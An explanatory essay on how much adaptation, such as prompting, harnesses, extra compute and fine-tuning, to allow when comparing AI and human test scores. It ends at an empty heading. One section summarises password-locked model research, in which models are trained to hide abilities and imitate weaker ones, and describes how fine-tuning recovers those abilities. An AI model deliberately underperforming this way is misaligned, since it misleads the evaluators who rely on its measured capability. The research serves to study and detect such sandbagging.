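# How much task-specific adaptation to allow when comparing AI and human competence

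## What counts as task-specific adaptation?

Task-specific adaptation is anything that people or software do to fit a system to a particular task or test, before or during scoring. Evaluators usually compare AI systems with people by testing a model on a set of exam questions or jobs and putting its score next to a human baseline, meaning the measured result of people on the same items. Someone first has to decide how much help the model gets. It might get only instructions, or it might also get worked examples, a calculator, several tries at each question, or extra training on last year's paper. The allowance is the rule that sets which adaptation a comparison permits, and how much.

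### Tao's olympiad

In July 2025, around the time OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao argued on Mastodon against treating AI capability as a "singular quantity". He wrote that a tool's capability varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance it gets, and on how people report the results.

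The illustration uses human contestants. Each country sends six high-school students, who face three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day and only pen and paper. They may not talk to one another or to their team leader. In 2025 a gold medal took 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five problems solved out of six. Tao then changes the rules:

- The students get several days for each problem. (In a science-fiction variant, the leader puts them in a machine where years pass during the four and a half hours.)
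- The leader rewrites the problems in a form the students find easier.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof-checking programs, textbooks and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and share their dead ends.
- The leader hints at good approaches and steps in when a student is wasting time.
- Every student hands in a solution, and the leader submits only the best.
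- If no solution is good enough, the leader quietly withdraws the team, and nobody hears that it took part.

Although the students still write every solution, Tao says a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these changes. Most of the changes have a close AI equivalent. Emily Riehl (2025), in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, makes the same comparison for models that generate many solutions and then pick the strongest. The quiet withdrawal is different because it only hides failures and doesn't help anyone solve a problem.

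Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, reproduces the whole argument and grants that it is valid, but doubts that it matters much, because 99.99 per cent of high-school students would still almost always score zero if given nearly all of these advantages. That seems right, and it is a good answer to the claim that generous rules explain the whole result. It is less useful for comparing contestants and machines that are already close in level, where the dispute is about the difference between bronze and gold.

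Tao's changes also leave the students themselves as they were. With an AI system, an engineer can alter the contestant.

### One exam, nine kinds of help

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a convenient running example. It has fifteen problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark the exam. An outsider who wants a language model to do better on it can change the input text, the software around the model, or the weights, which are the billions of internal numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) groups prompting, tools and scaffolding as "inference-time enhancements", because they work on a model's inputs and outputs while it runs.

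| Kind of adaptation | What changes | Who supplies it | When | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Input | The evaluator | Before the test | Almost nothing |
| Demonstrations | Input | The evaluator, from solved problems | Before the test | More text to process at every question |
| Tuned prompt | Input | Another model, using practice problems | Before the test | A few dollars, once |
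| Tools and harness | Surrounding software | An engineer or a code-writing model | Before the test, for use during it | Engineering time or up to hundreds of dollars, plus extra running costs |
| Test-time compute | Length or number of attempts | The system, within a set budget | During the test | Often 10 to 200 times a plain answer |
| Test-time training | Weights, often temporarily | The system, by a procedure an engineer wrote | During the test | A short training run per item or per test |
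| Fine-tuning | Weights | An engineer with example solutions | Before the test | Usually under 1% of pre-training compute, plus the examples |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | Weights | An engineer supplies problems and marking; the model supplies attempts | Before the test | Often tens of thousands of attempts |
| On-the-job learning | Stored notes, or weights | The system, from its own work | Between one task and the next | Grows with the work |

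### Changing the input

A test that provides only instructions is called zero-shot. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a zero-shot test in *optimize_anything*. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini answered 46.7 per cent of the 2025 AIME correctly with a single generic sentence as its prompt.

Demonstrations are worked examples in the prompt, and using them is also called few-shot prompting. For the AIME, the evaluator would paste in a few old problems with full solutions. The model picks up the format and perhaps the method, but its weights stay the same, so the effect ends with the prompt. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the task. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such gains as how many times more training compute an unaided model would need to reach the same score. For demonstrations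 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, they estimated more than 26 times, at five to fifty times the running cost. The gains on other tests were lower. They worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. In contrast, *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) reports a small trial, with 20 questions and five models, where the differences between prompting styles were no bigger than the noise between runs. The researchers chose zero-shot testing, partly because people also answer such questions without seeing examples first.

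The evaluator can also automate the wording of the prompt. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. A program runs the current prompt on a handful of practice problems and keeps a full record, including the model's reasoning and any error messages. A language model uses the record and the scores to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same problems, the program adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger practice set. The next round starts from a prompt in the pool that has the best score on at least one problem, so a prompt with an unusual strength can still be used even if its average score is mediocre.

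*optimize_anything* applied this to the AIME, using the 2022 to 2024 exams for practice and the 2025 exam as the test. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 46.7 to 60 per cent. The prompt grew from one sentence to six rules of the kind a maths teacher gives, such as defining variables, stating the constraints before using them, and going back to the last correct step after a dead end. None concerns a particular problem. Other tuned prompts contain more of their practice material. For a task that needs two rounds of document search, GEPA turned a one-line prompt into a long page of advice, including a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago.

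The AIME tuning cost $6.44. With a cheaper model doing the rewriting, it cost $3.71 but the score reached only 50 per cent, so the result depends partly on which model does the rewriting. These costs are typical. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports costs between $0.21 and $4.80 for tuning runs with a related method. A simpler method may be enough. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, had a model look at random demonstrations and write candidate prompts, then kept whichever scored best on practice items. On GPT-4.1-mini, this matched GEPA's average accuracy with 55 per cent fewer attempts, though more elaborate methods still did better on some open-ended and reasoning-heavy tasks.

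### Changing the software around the model

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs the loop in which it acts. On an AIME problem, for example, the model might write a short program to count cases. The harness runs the program and returns the result, and the model corrects itself and tries again.

Models can now build harnesses too. Agrawal and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash redesign its own harness for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The harness grew from ten lines of code that called the model once to a program of over 300 lines that proposes a rule, writes code for it, checks the code against the examples, makes up to two repairs and falls back on a direct guess if those fail. Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose from 32.5 to 89.5 per cent with no change to the model's weights. The search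 cost $144.70, nearly all of it for running the candidate harnesses.

It is harder to tell whose competence a score reflects when a stronger model builds the harness for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave various builder models 195 labelled practice questions about what characters in a story believe or want, and hid the main test from them. The target, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.49 on its own. With a harness it averaged 0.76, and the best harness took it to 0.91, well above the 0.62 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without one. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into fixed code, sending each type of question to its own routine and enforcing the answer format. Over half of the harnesses contained code that solved some questions by itself. GPT-5.4-mini did reach 0.91, but part of the credit belongs to the builder. Harnesses did not always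 help, and Gemini-3.5-flash, a stronger target, fell from 0.82 to 0.77 on one of the four tests.

Test-time compute is computation spent while answering. The model can reason for longer, or answer the same AIME problem 64 times and submit the most common number. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that step-by-step reasoning took about ten times as much computation as a plain answer, and that having a second model choose among 100 candidates took about 200 times as much. Long reasoning has since become normal for models, so the question is now how much computation to allow. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described the company's earlier o1 model as thinking for seconds and its olympiad model as thinking for hours.

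### Changing the weights

Test-time training updates a model's weights during the test, using examples that the test supplies. Each ARC-AGI puzzle comes with several solved examples, so a system can train a temporary copy of the model on them, answer the puzzle, and discard the copy. An AIME exam contains no solved problems, so there is little to train on.

Fine-tuning happens earlier, when an engineer collects AIME problems with good solutions and trains the model to produce similar ones. This takes far less data and compute than pre-training, the first broad training on very large amounts of text. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation) for fine-tuning on examples and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pre-training. Those are roughly 0.1 and 1.6 per cent of the pre-training compute,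 not counting the work of the people who wrote and rated the examples. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* that low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs less compute because it updates under 1 per cent of a model's weights, typically matches full fine-tuning.

Training is a one-time expense, whereas a long prompt adds to the cost of every question. In *YIELD* (2026), a study of models that conduct interviews, the prompted models averaged 540 tokens (word fragments) on academic interviews, compared with 180 for the trained models. The trained models were also much better at predicting what real interviewers said next.

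Reinforcement learning on the task doesn't require anyone to write solutions. The model attempts many AIME problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This can take many attempts. Agrawal and colleagues used 24,000 per task to train a small open model, but prompts tuned with their GEPA method did 6 per cent better on average across six tasks, with as few as a thirty-fifth of the attempts. So changing the weights does not always improve performance more than changing the prompt. Developers can also combine the two, as in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which retunes the prompts after every six steps of reinforcement learning.

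On-the-job learning, also called continual learning, is improvement that comes from doing the work and carries over from one task to the next. A model might sit the 2022 AIME, study its marks, write notes, and use them when it sits the 2023 paper. Jiang and colleagues describe two ways to do this without retraining: memory, which stores past experience, and skills, which are reusable written procedures. Updating the weights instead risks the model losing old abilities as it gains new ones. The *optimize_anything* experiments come close to the AIME example, except that an optimiser wrote the notes, rather than an agent in the course of ordinary work. The optimiser tuned a file of advice on working with one software library. This cost about $50 and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on tasks with that library from 79.3 to 98.3 per cent. The same file raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from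 94.8 to 100 per cent.

### What falls outside

Adaptation prepares a system for a kind of question, and its benefit should carry over to questions that nobody had at the time. That is why the AIME experiment used earlier years' exams for practice. Leaked answers don't count as adaptation. If the 2025 AIME solutions were in a model's training data, or the model could look them up during the exam, a high score might show only recall.

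Some cases are hard to classify. BigToM, one of the tests that Qian and colleagues used, is built from templates, and the best harnesses used regularities in it to answer every hidden question correctly without access to the answers. But some of those regularities probably came from how BigToM is built, and might help little on a differently written test of the same ability.

Pre-training also doesn't count as adaptation, because every model receives it and it isn't aimed at a particular test. Neither does general training in following instructions, although Jiang and colleagues use "adaptation" for any improvement after pre-training. Training on the test task is harder to classify. It prepares a model for the kind of task in a test without using the test's own items, as when a developer adds large amounts of competition mathematics to the training data. It counts as adaptation here, but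 outsiders often cannot see it, and it isn't confined to one model. Brown said that the mathematical data OpenAI gathered while working towards its olympiad result would also go into future models.

### Different allowances, different questions

GPT-4.1-mini scored 46.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME when simply asked the questions, and 60 per cent after about six dollars' worth of adaptation using old exam papers. Both scores are correct, but they reflect different amounts of adaptation. A score with a harness measures a whole product, not just the model, and a score after fine-tuning measures what the model can do with further training.

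How much adaptation an evaluator should allow depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone shows on one occasion under particular conditions. A zero-shot score may understate a model's competence. Safety testers want to know whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, so they work on elicitation, getting the model to show the most it can do. A researcher interested in intelligence may care more about skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, and heavy preparation distorts that measurement. Someone tracking progress may report an emergent ability, one that seems absent in smaller models and appears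 abruptly in larger ones, and would need to check that both were allowed the same adaptation. Whether a model matches people on an exam can therefore depend on how much preparation the model and the people were each allowed.

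## Does adaptation reveal an ability or create one?

With the tuned prompt, GPT-4.1-mini solved two more of the fifteen AIME problems. The model may already have been able to solve them, in which case its score with the original one-sentence prompt underestimated its ability. Or the advice in the tuned prompt may have taught it something new, in which case it would be fair to compare the higher score with those of people who had also been taught.

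### Having an ability and being able to acquire it

Noam Chomsky drew the modern distinction between competence and performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is what the speaker actually says, including slips caused by tiredness, distraction and limited memory. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction so that it doesn't depend on a machine knowing anything. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student does well by cheating or a well-prepared student panics and does badly.

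Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to people and machines in 2020. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains his argument that a gap between human and machine scores may come from how researchers gave the task to each, and may be weak evidence about ability.

An older distinction, from Aristotle's *On the Soul*, is more useful for judging adaptation. Aristotle's example was grammar, but speaking a language works too. Someone who has never studied Greek can speak it only in the sense that they could learn it, while a Greek speaker who is silent can speak it already. Chomsky's distinction separates the silent Greek speaker from the talking one, but disputes over adaptation are mostly about whether a model resembles the silent speaker or the person who has yet to learn. This is easy to tell with people, because learning Greek takes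 years. But a model may pick up a new skill in minutes of fine-tuning, and an observer who sees only the scores before and after can't tell whether the skill is new.

### A conditional account of ability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer an exact definition. Their starting point is an old idea in philosophy, that a person is able to do something if they would succeed on trying. The argument for applying it to models has five steps:

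1. A model consists of its architecture and weights. The prompt, the sampling settings and any surrounding software are background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases.
2. A claim about an ability needs a set of questions and a criterion for success.
3. Success has to be reliable. A program that prints random words will occasionally answer any question correctly.
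4. Bad conditions do not remove an ability. An expert who misjudges a vase in the dark can still tell a forgery. So it is enough that the model succeeds reliably under some set of conditions.
5. Success must not be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the right answer says nothing about addition.

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when it tries. They use "trying" as shorthand for cases where the best explanation of the model's output is that the output was directed at the task, and they leave open whether models have intentions. They propose a behavioural test for trying. The answer should change when the evaluator changes something relevant, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant,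 such as writing "plus" for the plus sign. The evaluator discards answers that fail the test and counts how many of the rest are correct. If hardly any answers remain, the evidence is weak.

On this account, demonstrations mainly get a model to attempt the right task, whereas step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Both are background conditions, so the model already had the ability. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore give each one the prompt that suits it best, even if the prompts differ.

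Fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model. Strictly speaking, a later success shows only what the new model can do. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and continuing its training. But they accept that if the fine-tuning needs very little compute relative to the original training, success is indirect evidence that the earlier model already had the ability. The compute needed could also measure how hard the ability is to elicit. They suggest treating an especially complex harness as a new model too.

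Safety training that uses human ratings is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin argue that it makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often without making the attempts less likely to succeed, since adversarial prompts and light fine-tuning can undo the effect. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could ever produce an attempt, most people would say the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. To handle this case, they suggest requiring that the model have some real probability of taking the successful action.

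For setting an allowance, a bigger difficulty is how much the phrase "some background conditions" lets in. Suppose the prompt contains an entire French–English dictionary. The model's translation changes when the French word changes and stays the same when the question is reworded, so it passes the behavioural test. Harding and Sharadin say that the requirement to try excludes prompts where the model only repeats what the user told it. That works when the prompt contains a single answer, but it is hard to see how the test would exclude the dictionary. (They accept that the test is imperfect and that researchers may need to look inside the model.)

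*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) uses a simpler rule and the same example. A model has an ability if it shows it on some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the ability itself. An evaluator may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, for example, but may not paste in a dictionary. "Reasonable" is vague, but to apply it the evaluator has to consider how much of the answer came from the prompt.

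### When to excuse a failure

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are too quick to treat a language model's failure as inability. Researchers often dismiss a model's success as a trick, but they rarely look for causes of failure other than inability. Psychologists question both the successes and the failures of human subjects. Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested.

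A model may fail at a task it has the ability to do because it uses too little computation. One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the user chooses. It was asked to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then had to get larger jars. After a few steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps it correctly favoured "glow sticks", though its weights and the question had not changed. Memorised answers can also interfere with an ability. Some small networks trained on clock arithmetic had already formed a general method, but they still failed on new problems until further training removed the answers they had memorised earlier.

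A separate mistake, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss an ability because the model's method is unlike a human's. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also share people's patterns of error and uncertainty. A calculator is human-level at long division without being human-like. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses another bias, "anthropofabulation", which is the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. On grammar tests, it might lead a researcher to demand near-perfect accuracy from a model while ignoring the mistakes people make on the same sentences. Andrew Lampinen found that one apparent human advantage in grammar disappeared once the models also got some preparation.

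An obvious objection is that if we excuse every failure, a model has every ability that anyone could teach it, and the word "competence" stops being useful. A dispute about analogies shows where we might draw the line. Models did well when researchers asked them to continue patterns of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, found that scores dropped, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the drop.

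Letting a model run code to count seems fair in a test of analogy, much like giving a student pen and paper, but in a test of counting the code would supply the ability being tested. An evaluator therefore has to say which ability the test is about before deciding which help is incidental. This answers part of the objection, because an evaluator can excuse a failure at counting without crediting the model with everything it might learn. It doesn't settle whether "ideal conditions" may include training, but treating a fine-tuned model as a new model helps with that question.

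### Incidental demands and small models

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word. Developmental psychologists conclude that a test that requires speech can hide what a child understands, and that such extra demands lower younger children's scores the most. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of which had been fine-tuned.

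They tested four abilities, each in a more demanding and a less demanding form. For number-pattern puzzles and trick word problems, the model either had to write out an answer or only had to give the correct option on a list a higher probability than the wrong ones. For grammar and for guessing the last word of a passage, they either asked the model a question or measured its probabilities directly. In the direct version of the grammar test, a model passes if it gives "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

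Models generally scored higher on the less demanding form, and the gap between the forms tended to be larger in smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar (only just for grammar, at p = 0.046), but not for the trick problems. The Pythia models didn't follow the pattern, possibly because their developers trained them on roughly a tenth as much text. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots from one model's training. On number patterns and word prediction, the ability showed up earlier with the less demanding form.

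This is good evidence that an ability can be present and hidden. Reading off a model's probabilities changes no weights and gives no examples, so it can't have taught the model anything. The trick problems call for more caution. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct answer is $1.50. The smaller models slightly preferred correct answers to tempting ones, but they much more strongly preferred odd answers that were neither. The less demanding form compares only the correct answer and the tempting one, so it leaves out the mistakes these models would make. Hu and Frank argue that lower demands make a test purer rather than more lenient. That is convincing for grammar, but the trick-problem results are weak evidence that these models had a hidden ability to solve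 the chair problem.

### Hiding a skill and getting it back

Usually nobody knows in advance whether a model has an ability that it doesn't show. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by training models to hide abilities they were known to have. They were concerned with deliberate underperformance, but the method is useful for studying elicitation in general. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion. The score with the password showed how much ability was hidden. The researchers then tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning the locked model without the password.

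On tasks with long answers, training many times on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a page of working and is easier for a model to memorise.

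Training a model on one recognisable group of problems also restored its performance on other groups. Fine-tuning could even restore skills locked with a different password.

Training did not always recover the locked model's full ability. When the task was to explain why a piece of code was wrong, training on good reference explanations never brought the model up to its score with the password. Training on samples from the strong model it had learned to imitate brought it very close, so the problem was probably that the reference explanations were hard for it to copy. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked model above Llama's own level but left it short of its full ability, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance without good demonstrations if the model's starting answers were good enough. A developer could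 therefore fine-tune a model and still underestimate it, especially on tasks where no human can provide a good demonstration.

These locks were artificial, and a skill hidden by a researcher with some fine-tuning may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues got broadly similar results with models they locked from the start of training. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built a more robust lock, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Better prompts could still recover the model's performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered its coding performance.

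### Telling revealing from teaching

Ordinary models have no password to check against, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs. The most common is that very little data was enough to produce the improvement. One solved coding problem can't contain the ability to solve thousands of different ones, so most of that ability must have been in the model already. But needing more data doesn't show that the ability was missing. On MMLU, models needed hundreds of examples even though they already had the knowledge. A small amount of data can also teach a small thing, as when one sentence gives a model the rules of an invented game. It makes more sense to compare what the added material contains with how broad the improvement is.

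Transfer to other tasks is another sign that adaptation revealed an ability rather than created one. When training on one group of problems brings back unrelated skills, the training probably didn't teach those skills, because the data contained nothing about them. Transfer between similar tasks is weaker evidence, since advice such as going back to the last correct step would help with many kinds of mathematics whether or not it was new to the model.

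A researcher can also try the same data on a weaker model. If the ability comes from the data, the weaker model should improve too. The password experiments include an unplanned version of this test. To make the weak coding model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on the strong model's answers to about 380 problems, a tenth of the total. It was still poor enough for the locked model to imitate, while the locked model often needed only one demonstration to recover. However, the demonstrations came from a different source than the weak model's training data. A weaker model might also fail because it learns slowly, so the test can't distinguish a model that already has the ability from one that learns it exceptionally quickly.

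It also helps to know how often the model succeeded before adaptation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, classes tasks as effectively impossible, reliably solved or in between, based on the probability that a model solves them with a fixed amount of computation. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, so reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce. Raising its success rate to 90 per cent is closer to making an ability dependable than to creating one. The initial success rate is not always a good guide, however. A locked model may almost never solve a hard problem that it could solve with the password, and a program that prints random words occasionally succeeds without having the ability.

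None of these signs is conclusive alone, but several together can be stronger evidence. The evidence that adaptation revealed an ability is strongest when a small amount of general help improves one model broadly and a weaker model much less. The tuned AIME prompt seems mostly to have revealed an ability, because its advice was general, but the evidence is modest because the gain was only two problems.

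### Who gets the credit for a harness?

A harness can contain far more than general advice. Qian and colleagues' best harness nearly doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score on questions about story characters. They had told the builder models to reduce the target model's "cognitive load", and many builders did so by writing code that answered questions without consulting the target. Qian and colleagues recorded how often this happened in some of the runs. Each row below is a single run, except the row that gives the score without a harness.

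| Builder of the harness | Questions answered by code or rules | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.49 |
| Opus 4.7, medium effort | 10% | 0.66 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 69% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 100% | 0.88 |

In the last row, GPT-5.4-mini answered none of the questions. The score of 0.88 reflects what Opus 4.7 could work out from the practice questions and turn into a program. It does not reveal a hidden ability of GPT-5.4-mini, since the evaluator could have replaced that model with any other, or removed it, without changing the score. Much the same is true of the best run, where the target model handled only about one question in seven. Across the runs with records of how questions were answered, scores rose with the share answered by code or rules (a correlation of 0.72).

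In the Sonnet run, by contrast, even if the code got all of its questions right, GPT-5.4-mini must have answered roughly three-quarters of the rest correctly to reach 0.87. Without a harness, it answered about half of all the questions correctly, and the ones the code left to it were probably not the easy ones. So this harness does seem to have revealed some ability in the model, although Sonnet still chose how to break each question down.

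Qian and colleagues describe harnesses as recovering "latent competence", partly because the gains were largest where the unaided model had the most room to improve. But code that ignores the model would produce the same pattern. A program that scores 90 per cent without using the model would add 40 points to a score of 50 but only 10 to a score of 80. Their other description, of the builder as a "compiler of task competence", fits the code-heavy runs better.

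A simple check is to run the same harness with a much weaker model, or with guesses in place of the model's answers. Whatever score remains comes from the harness. The rest depends on both the model and the harness, so it is most accurate to attribute it to the combination. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agentic system as a language model plus a harness. Harding and Sharadin likewise separate what a model can do from what someone can do by using it. An engineer who wraps a weak model in a thousand lines of good code has shown that an engineer with that model can do the task.

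A model has a stronger claim to credit for its gains when it builds its own harness. GPT-5.4-mini did this in six runs and gained 0.17 to 0.22 on average, depending on the coding platform. Harnesses from other builders gave it 0.27 to 0.31 on the same platforms, so it could achieve much of the typical improvement without a stronger model's help. In the runs with records, though, the code and rules it wrote answered 31 to 75 per cent of the questions. Some of what it showed was therefore programming skill, which is a real competence but different from understanding what a character believes. It also had the practice questions and their answers to study first, which is more preparation than most people would get before such a test.

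## Why do some tests forbid preparation, and can they?

Qian and colleagues had to check how often their harnesses answered without the model to find out how much of a score came from the model itself. Evaluators can't always inspect a system that way, and some prefer to forbid preparation instead. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gave the best-known argument for forbidding it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

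### Buying skill

Chollet was objecting to a habit in AI research. Researchers would pick something that takes intelligence in people, such as chess, and count a machine's success at it as progress towards intelligence. The argument against this has four steps:

1. People learn chess in limited time, using abilities that also serve them elsewhere. Skill at chess is therefore some evidence of a person's general ability.
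2. A machine can get the skill in other ways. A programmer can write the knowledge in, or a developer can supply so many examples that almost every new position resembles an old one. With enough examples, even a program that looks up the nearest stored case would play well.
3. With no limit on built-in knowledge or data, a developer can buy any level of skill at one task for a machine that can do nothing else.
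4. So a score reflects what the developer put in as well as what the machine did with it, and skill alone does not show intelligence.

Chollet proposes measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead. The full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training, but for a single task it is roughly:

efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

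Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system has at the start, and experience is the share that it picks up from training. Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone could not get just by finding the simplest rule that fits the training examples. It is high when the test differs a lot from the training. Here are two systems facing the same new family of puzzles, with invented numbers:

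| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (share of puzzles solved) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Efficiency | 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.3 = 1.6 |

System A's developers built in half of what it needs to solve the puzzles and then trained it on thousands of similar ones. System B started with a few general ideas and saw a handful of examples. A has the higher score, but B is eight times as efficient and would probably do better on a different kind of puzzle. If B's developers gave it the same preparation as A, it might score 0.9 too, and anyone who saw only the scores would think the two systems were equal.

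An employer who needs the puzzles solved can reasonably ignore this argument and choose A. The argument concerns only what a score lets us infer about tasks that the developers did not prepare for.

Chollet's formula counts preparation against a system but doesn't forbid it. Nobody can calculate how much to count, because Chollet defines the quantities in the formula by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which no general method can compute, and because developers rarely publish everything they trained on. A test designer can avoid the calculation by trying to keep preparation close to zero for everyone, and Chollet designed a test to do that.

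### The coloured-grid puzzles

The 2019 paper introduced the test, now called ARC-AGI-1. It consists of the rule-finding puzzles described earlier, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The rules draw on ideas people acquire very early, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. Chollet also kept some puzzles private, because a developer who knows the problems can write the solutions into the system. He wanted to test for "developer-aware generalization", meaning success on problems that are new to both the system and its developers.

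Programs did badly for years. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent.

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop set up a nonprofit foundation that maintains the tests and runs competitions on them. In that year's competition the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024). The main advance was test-time training, in which a system trains on each puzzle's examples, and it reached 53.5 per cent on the private puzzles. This differs from the preparation that Chollet wanted to keep out, because a human solver sees the same examples. In terms of the formula, the system is getting more skill from the same experience.

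The preparation teams do before the test is harder to reconcile with the argument. The competition lets them train on as many home-made puzzles as they like. NVIDIA's team won in 2025, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, by generating artificial puzzles, training a small model on them and adding test-time training. It scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize's testing policy also sets no limit on the computation used to pre-train a model in a submitted solution. So the tests limit what a system can learn from each puzzle, but they don't account for most of the denominator in Chollet's formula.

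### Was o3 prepared?

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model was tested on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation calls semi-private, because it keeps them unpublished but has to send them to outside companies' models. The model scored 75.7 per cent with 6 attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the computation and cost about $4,560 a puzzle, it scored 87.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. The foundation had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

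OpenAI had told the foundation that it trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, but gave no further details. Critics objected that OpenAI had prepared for a test meant to measure what a system can do without preparation. As far as anyone knew, earlier models such as GPT-4o had received no such training, so the extra preparation might explain part of the jump from 5 per cent to 75.7 per cent.

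However, the foundation publishes the training puzzles for people to use. OpenAI used about 300 of the 400 in the public training set, and none of these were among the 100 semi-private puzzles used for scoring. Since each puzzle has its own rule, the training puzzles could not have contained the rules of the scored ones. But o3 could have learned from them how the puzzles work in general, including what sorts of rule to try first.

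A test of the same model without the training would have shown how much the training mattered. The foundation had not run that test when it published the result, and in April 2025 OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it was releasing was a different version. The score is good evidence that o3 could solve puzzles it had never seen, but much weaker evidence about how it would have done if this kind of puzzle had been new to it.

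### When a model already knows the format

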